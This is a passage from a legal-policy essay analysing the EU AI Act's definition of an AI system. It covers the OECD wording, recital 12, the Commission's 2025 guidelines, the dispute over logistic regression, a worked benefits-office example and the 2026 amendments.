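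They have a point, since a broad definition achieves little if a company can exempt itself at the next step. But the filter would also have helped makers of trivial software, for whom Haataja and Bryson had earlier wanted lighter duties. Their own solution, a sliding scale of effort, seems better, because a provider who underestimates the risk would still have some duties.

### The OECD definition and its revision

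The OECD adopted its first definition on 22 May 2019 as part of a set of AI principles. It described an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, and that operates with varying levels of autonomy. In her chapter in the volume edited by Raue and colleagues, Bryson writes that the national delegates apparently spent the first 11 of their 12 months arguing about what AI is, but she approves of the current definition.

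That definition is a revision from November 2023, when the EU's negotiators were still at work. The OECD explained the main changes:

- Objectives can now be "explicit or implicit" and no longer have to be "human-defined". Developers may program a self-driving car to obey traffic rules, for instance, without ever stating the objective of protecting lives. A language model picks up some of its objectives from human text and feedback.
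- The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", where the old text said only that it makes them. This draws attention to the role of input, which can include rules as well as data.
- "Content" joins the list of outputs, to make clear that generative AI is included.
- "Physical" environments replace "real" ones, because virtual environments are real too.
- AI systems now vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment" as well as their autonomy. Some, such as recommender systems, keep changing as people use them.

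The most important word for the AI Act is "infers", which the OECD uses broadly. A system infers when it computes an output by passing an input through one or more models and algorithms. An image classifier does this when it runs the pixels of a photograph through a neural network. A long list of benefit rules could arguably count as a model in this sense too. The Council, however, had used the same verb hoping to exclude ordinary software.

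The EU adopted the OECD's new wording a month after the revision, but some of that wording probably came from the EU's own earlier drafts. Trincado Castán finds "content" in the Commission's proposal, the ability to infer in the Council's text, and "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical" environments in Parliament's. The OECD said the update was a timely chance to align its definition with lawmaking in the EU and Japan.

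The main benefit of a shared definition is that a company selling in several countries only has to determine once whether its product is AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used identical wording in a draft AI treaty published on 18 December 2023. The United States was less aligned, since its executive order of October 2023 used an older definition based on the 2019 text. Renda and Engler had considered alignment essential if other countries were to copy the Act, though both doubted that other countries would. The shared definition may also have helped politically, because neither the Council of the EU nor the European Parliament had to accept the other's text.

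The OECD wrote its definition for a non-binding recommendation, not to decide who has legal duties. Its explanatory memorandum, published in March 2024, clarifies what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation" (OECD, 2024). A vague boundary does little harm in that context, but in the AI Act it can determine whether a company has to go through a conformity assessment.

### Article 3(1), clause by clause

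Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The table compares the definition they agreed on, which became law in 2024, with the three earlier texts.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Software | A system | A machine-based system | A machine-based system |
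| Techniques named in the definition | Three groups, in Annex I | Machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches | None | None |
| What the system infers | Nothing required | How to achieve objectives | Nothing required | How to generate outputs |
| Autonomy | In a recital only | "Elements of autonomy" | "Varying levels" | "Varying levels" |
| Programs that only follow human rules | No exclusion | Excluded by a recital | No exclusion | Excluded by a recital |

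Most of the final definition's clauses exclude very little:

- "A machine-based system" means only that the system runs on machines.
- "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" requires some independence from human involvement. The Act sets no minimum level, and Trincado Castán expects disputes about where it lies.
- "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" refers to systems that go on learning in use. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes can still be AI.
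- "For explicit or implicit objectives" covers goals that nobody wrote down. Some critics feared that this invited science-fiction ideas of machines with aims of their own, but the OECD's example of the self-driving car shows a more ordinary meaning.
- "Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" is the only real test. The Council had asked whether a system infers how to achieve its objectives, which suggests that it works out a method. Inferring how to generate an output could mean no more than calculating one.
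- The outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", are examples, and it is enough that they "can influence physical or virtual environments".

The Act departs from the OECD's text mainly on autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD says in a separate sentence that AI systems differ in both. The Act moves them into the definition, so a system must have some autonomy to count as AI. It also keeps the phrase "operate with varying levels", which the OECD had just dropped because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

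### What recital 12 takes back

The Council's concern about ordinary software remains in recital 12, which says that the definition should distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches" and should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Council had put a nearly identical sentence in recital 6, and Parliament had left it out.

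The recital also sets a stricter standard for inference than the OECD does. It uses the word for both the process of obtaining outputs and the capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. A spreadsheet obtains outputs but doesn't derive a model. The capability to infer must also go beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. Slovenia's presidency had put those three words into the definition in 2021.

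Machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches reappear in the recital as techniques that make inference possible. Trincado Castán reads them as examples, because the recital uses the word "include" and because a closed list would contradict the article. On this reading, a new method could qualify without an amendment, as Haataja and Bryson had wanted when they asked for the Commission's annex to be merely indicative.

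The final recital is harder to follow on rule-based systems than the Council's version. It accepts systems that infer from "encoded knowledge", which people normally encode, but excludes systems whose rules come only from people. In 2021 Hildebrandt had objected to a similar conflict between recital and annex, and in 2022 Slovenia had again raised the problem of expert systems. The Council's recitals at least named expert systems and described how an inference engine works. The final recital does neither and no longer mentions logistic regression. The Commission also lost the power to settle such questions in binding implementing acts and can only issue guidelines.

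Parliament got an article without a list of techniques, and the Council got its exclusion, but only in Recital 12. A recital cannot override an article, but it can guide the interpretation of a vague word such as "infers". If a court followed the OECD's explanation of that word, Article 3(1) would cover a good deal of ordinary software. Companies and public authorities can cite Recital 12 to argue for a narrower reading.

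Trincado Castán supports the narrower reading. He thinks statistics software such as SPSS, which processes data according to programmed rules, should not count as AI. He responds to the objection that this could leave out harmful systems by saying that the definition was never meant to measure harm, since the Act assesses risk afterwards, based on how a system is used. But the Act does not assess systems that fall outside the definition, and these could include a benefits program whose rules officials wrote themselves.

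## What the adopted definition covers, 2025 and 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives the official reading of Article 3(1). The Commission approved a first version on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But Article 99 requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they enforce the Act, so a company that follows the guidelines has a good argument against a fine until a court disagrees.

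### Autonomy, adaptiveness and inference

Of the seven elements that the Commission counts in the definition, only autonomy, adaptiveness and inference need a closer look.

The European Commission requires an AI system to have some autonomy, but this requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. If a clerk types in the data and the program works out the result by itself, the program has "some degree of independence of action".

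The Commission also confirms that adaptiveness is optional.

The remaining element is inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". The OECD uses "inference" to mean computing an output from an input. The Commission ties it mainly to how developers build the system, and expects them to have used an AI technique, meaning machine learning or a logic- and knowledge-based approach. This reading covers less ordinary software than the OECD's, since every program computes outputs but most are built without an AI technique. The Commission nevertheless presents its reading as the broader one.

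On the Commission's reading, expert systems are AI. Paragraph 39 gives the example of early systems for medical diagnosis, so MYCIN would qualify. This is a useful clarification, because the Council's 2022 text named expert systems and the final recital dropped the mention, but it doesn't help much to distinguish AI from other software. The Commission writes that expert systems can reason by "sorting, searching, matching, chaining", and any database can sort and match. Paragraph 55 then mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes them different. The benefits program with several hundred if-then rules is therefore about as hard to classify as before.

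### Four kinds of excluded software

Paragraphs 42 to 51 describe four groups of software that the Commission considers too simple to be AI.

Basic data processing is the easiest exclusion to accept. These programs follow fixed, human-written instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The European Commission lists a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month, ordinary spreadsheet software, and a program that calculates an average from a survey. It also includes software that only describes data, such as a dashboard that shows sales by region but does not recommend which products to promote. The school's postcode check, the Center for Data Innovation's best example from 2021, almost certainly belongs in this group and so is no longer a problem.

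Many aids to optimisation, by contrast, do use machine learning. Weather services can train a model to approximate the behaviour of clouds and turbulence, which makes a physics-based forecast faster. A satellite operator can predict network traffic to share out bandwidth and power. The Commission excludes such systems because their adjustments improve the performance of a calculation and do not change a decision-making model "in an intelligent way". These systems are fairly harmless, and most would not have needed a conformity assessment even without the exclusion, because they are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

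Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. The Commission points out that the program doesn't need to learn from data. However, an expert system doesn't need to either. Minimax is also a search method, and paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI.

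The last excluded group is simple prediction systems. Examples are programs that forecast tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's, predict a share price from its historical average, or estimate how long a customer will wait for support. Few people are likely to object to these exclusions, but the rule in paragraph 49 is much wider than its examples. It excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically relies on machine learning.

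This is a strange test for a law about risk. Suppose a company sells a complex neural network for predicting which job applicants will stay for five years, and it does no better than a simple average. Read literally, paragraph 49 would exempt the network because it works badly, although applicants have more reason to worry about it than about one that works. The Commission probably did not intend this, since its examples are all trivial baselines that developers use to judge whether a better model is worth building. But a company with a weak product could still cite paragraph 49 to claim an exemption.

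The Commission's general reason for the exclusions is also awkward. In paragraph 41, the Commission justifies them by the systems' limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". That sounds a lot like adaptiveness, which the Commission had described as optional a few pages earlier. Lawyers writing in Data Protection Report (*The Commission's guidelines on AI systems*, 2025) could find no obvious logic behind the examples. They thought the Commission had repeated and magnified recital 12's contradictions over rules that people define, but they expected businesses to welcome some of the exclusions, including the one for regression.

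### The dispute over logistic regression

That exclusion is in paragraph 42, and its grammar is ambiguous. The European Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Regression could be an example of the excluded systems or of the traditional methods they speed up. On the second reading, the paragraph leaves open whether regression itself is AI. In the next sentence, the Commission says "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, which suggests that regression itself is excluded.

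Bertuzzi (2025) read it as a full exclusion in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, his report for the news service MLex on the day the guidelines came out. He added that the financial sector had asked for the exclusion, "most notably banks". Banks have an interest in it because credit scoring is a high-risk use and is commonly done with logistic regression.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, disagreed the next day. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it argued that paragraph 42 applies to regression only when it is used to aid optimisation. It relied on the Commission's distinction in paragraph 45 between improving how a system runs and adjusting its decision-making model. ICCL argued that a public authority using logistic regression to decide who is eligible for benefits is doing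 the second, so the system stays within the Act.

ICCL also found that the guidelines conflict with recital 12, under which any one of learning, reasoning and modelling takes a system beyond basic data processing. The Commission accepts that regression models can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing. ICCL called it "bizarre" to treat many years of established use as a sign that a system is basic. Bryson had made much the same point to the Google employee who judged risk by an algorithm's age. The criterion is also inconsistent with the rest of the guidelines, which count expert systems as AI although they are decades old.

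ICCL seems to have the better reading of the Act, though its argument from paragraph 45 is a little strained, because that paragraph is about systems that adjust themselves and a bank may fit its regression once and leave it alone. Its argument from the recital is stronger, because fitting a regression means learning weights from data, and the Council's 2022 text had named logistic regression as an example of machine learning. Bertuzzi may well be right, however, about what the Commission meant. A lender that treats its regression as exempt is taking a risk, but it could cite the wording in its defence.

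The dispute continued in 2026, when the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, responded to the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the group opposed suggestions to exclude linear and logistic regression from the high-risk list in Annex III, because such systems can seriously affect people's rights in credit scoring, insurance pricing and welfare decisions.

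### One benefits office, three systems

Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claimants and wants to choose whose eligibility to review. Its staff write a scoring rule by hand, using the three facts the office knows about each claimant: three points if they moved house in the past year, two if their income is irregular, and one if they returned a form late. The office reviews everyone with at least four points.

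Suppose the office instead fits a logistic regression to the results of past reviews, and the weights come out in the same proportions. The formula starts at −5, adds 0.8 for each point, and converts the total, z, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). For a claimant with four points, z is −5 + 4 × 0.8 = −1.8, which gives a chance of about 14 per cent that a review will find an overpayment. The office reviews everyone above 10 per cent.

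| Points | Claimants | Chance according to the regression | Reviewed under the points score | Reviewed under the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.7% | No | No |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.5% | No | No |
| 2 | 1,800 | 3.2% | No | No |
| 3 | 1,500 | 6.9% | No | No |
| 4 | 400 | 14.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 200 | 26.9% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 100 | 45.0% | Yes | Yes |

Each extra point raises the probability, so the regression ranks the claimants in the same order as the points score, and both select the same 700 people. The office could also train a neural network on the same past reviews. Its percentages might differ slightly but still put the same 700 people above the threshold.

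The office's use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. If the reviews influence the office's decisions too much for the Act's exemption for minor tasks to apply, whether the office and its supplier have high-risk duties depends only on the Act's definition of AI.

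| System | Commission's 2021 proposal | Final Act, read with the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Points score written by staff | Probably AI, as rules that people encoded | Probably not AI, as basic data processing |
| Logistic regression | AI, as machine learning or statistics | Disputed: not AI on Bertuzzi's reading, AI on ICCL's |
| Neural network | AI, as machine learning | AI, unless a court takes paragraph 49 literally |

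Under the 2021 proposal, all three would probably have been high-risk. Under the final Act, only the neural network clearly is, and even that is arguable because a points score gets exactly the same results. The distinction makes no difference to claimants, since all three systems will send reviewers to the wrong homes if renters move more often but are no more likely to be overpaid. But only the network's maker must check the data for such errors and document how the system works. Bryson warned about this kind of exemption.

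Grady's argument about opacity would favour the exemption, because anyone can understand a points score. But the Act's rules for AI systems would not require the office to show the score to anyone.

If the office fits the regression, notes that the weights are roughly three, two and one, and types those numbers into a spreadsheet, the result is identical to the spreadsheet the staff wrote by hand. But the European Commission counts a system as basic data processing only if it involves no learning at any stage of its life, and this one involved learning at the start. So on ICCL's view of regression, the spreadsheet with the fitted weights is AI and the identical one the staff wrote is not. Renda and Engler had raised the same problem with their copied decision tree.

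### What other laws still cover

Software outside the AI Act's definition must still comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if it processes personal data, whatever technique it uses. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. When the European Union amended the AI Act in 2026, it restated that the Act does not affect the GDPR. All 700 claimants therefore have rights over their data under any of the three systems. But Article 22 may not help them if an official makes the final decision, and the GDPR does not require the software's seller to go through a conformity assessment. Hildebrandt called this protection inadequate in 2021, and the exclusions from the Act's definition make her objection more important.

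Bryson puts more trust in product liability. In her chapter in the volume edited by Raue and colleagues, she welcomes the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes explicit that software is a product, and writes that liability now applies "to all software anyway". On that view, a maker whose software falls outside the AI Act's definition can still be sued. Liability offers a real remedy for a faulty medical program but a weaker one for the benefits office, because the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, and a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit has usually lost money. Liability also comes after the harm, whereas the AI Act requires checks beforehand.

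The definition matters less for most other software. The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. This is a slight overstatement, since Article 4 requires everyone who provides or uses an AI system professionally to support their staff's understanding of AI. But the duty is light, and the 2026 amendments specify that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A shop would therefore have very little extra to do if its demand forecast counted as AI. The exclusions make a large difference only where simple software does one of the listed jobs, which is also where campaigners most wanted the Act to apply.

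### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect in July 2026. It leaves Article 3(1) unchanged. In the rest of Article 3, it changes only one existing definition, that of a safety component, and adds two for smaller companies.

Other parts of the amended Act do bear on rule-based systems. A new Annex XIV sorts AI systems by technology, so that authorities can record which kinds each outside assessor is competent to check. Its first technological category covers "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" and systems based on search and optimisation. Article 10, on data quality, has a separate rule for high-risk systems built without training a model. Both provisions would make little sense if only machine learning could be AI, and unlike the guidelines, they are part of the law. They support the Commission on expert systems and make its exclusion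 of minimax harder to defend. They don't help classify the points score, because neither specifies how simple a set of rules can be before it stops being AI.

The amendments also partly meet Haataja and Bryson's request for lighter duties. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and must scale their quality management to their size. But Haataja and Bryson wanted the effort to match the product's risk, and eligibility for the simplified form depends on the company's size, however dangerous or trivial its system is.

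The European Commission kept its reading of the definition when it published draft guidance on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) refers readers to the 2025 guidelines and repeats that "not every software application or automated decision-making system" falls within the Act. A provider must therefore still initially decide for itself whether its product is AI, and then whether it is high-risk.

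The larger change postpones the high-risk duties. The European Union moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the date for AI in products with their own safety laws from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, and so are further copies of the same model. A bank could therefore keep using a neural network it introduced in November 2027, with no high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If a public authority such as a benefits office uses an older high-risk system, both the authority and the system's provider must comply by 2 August 2030, even without a design change.
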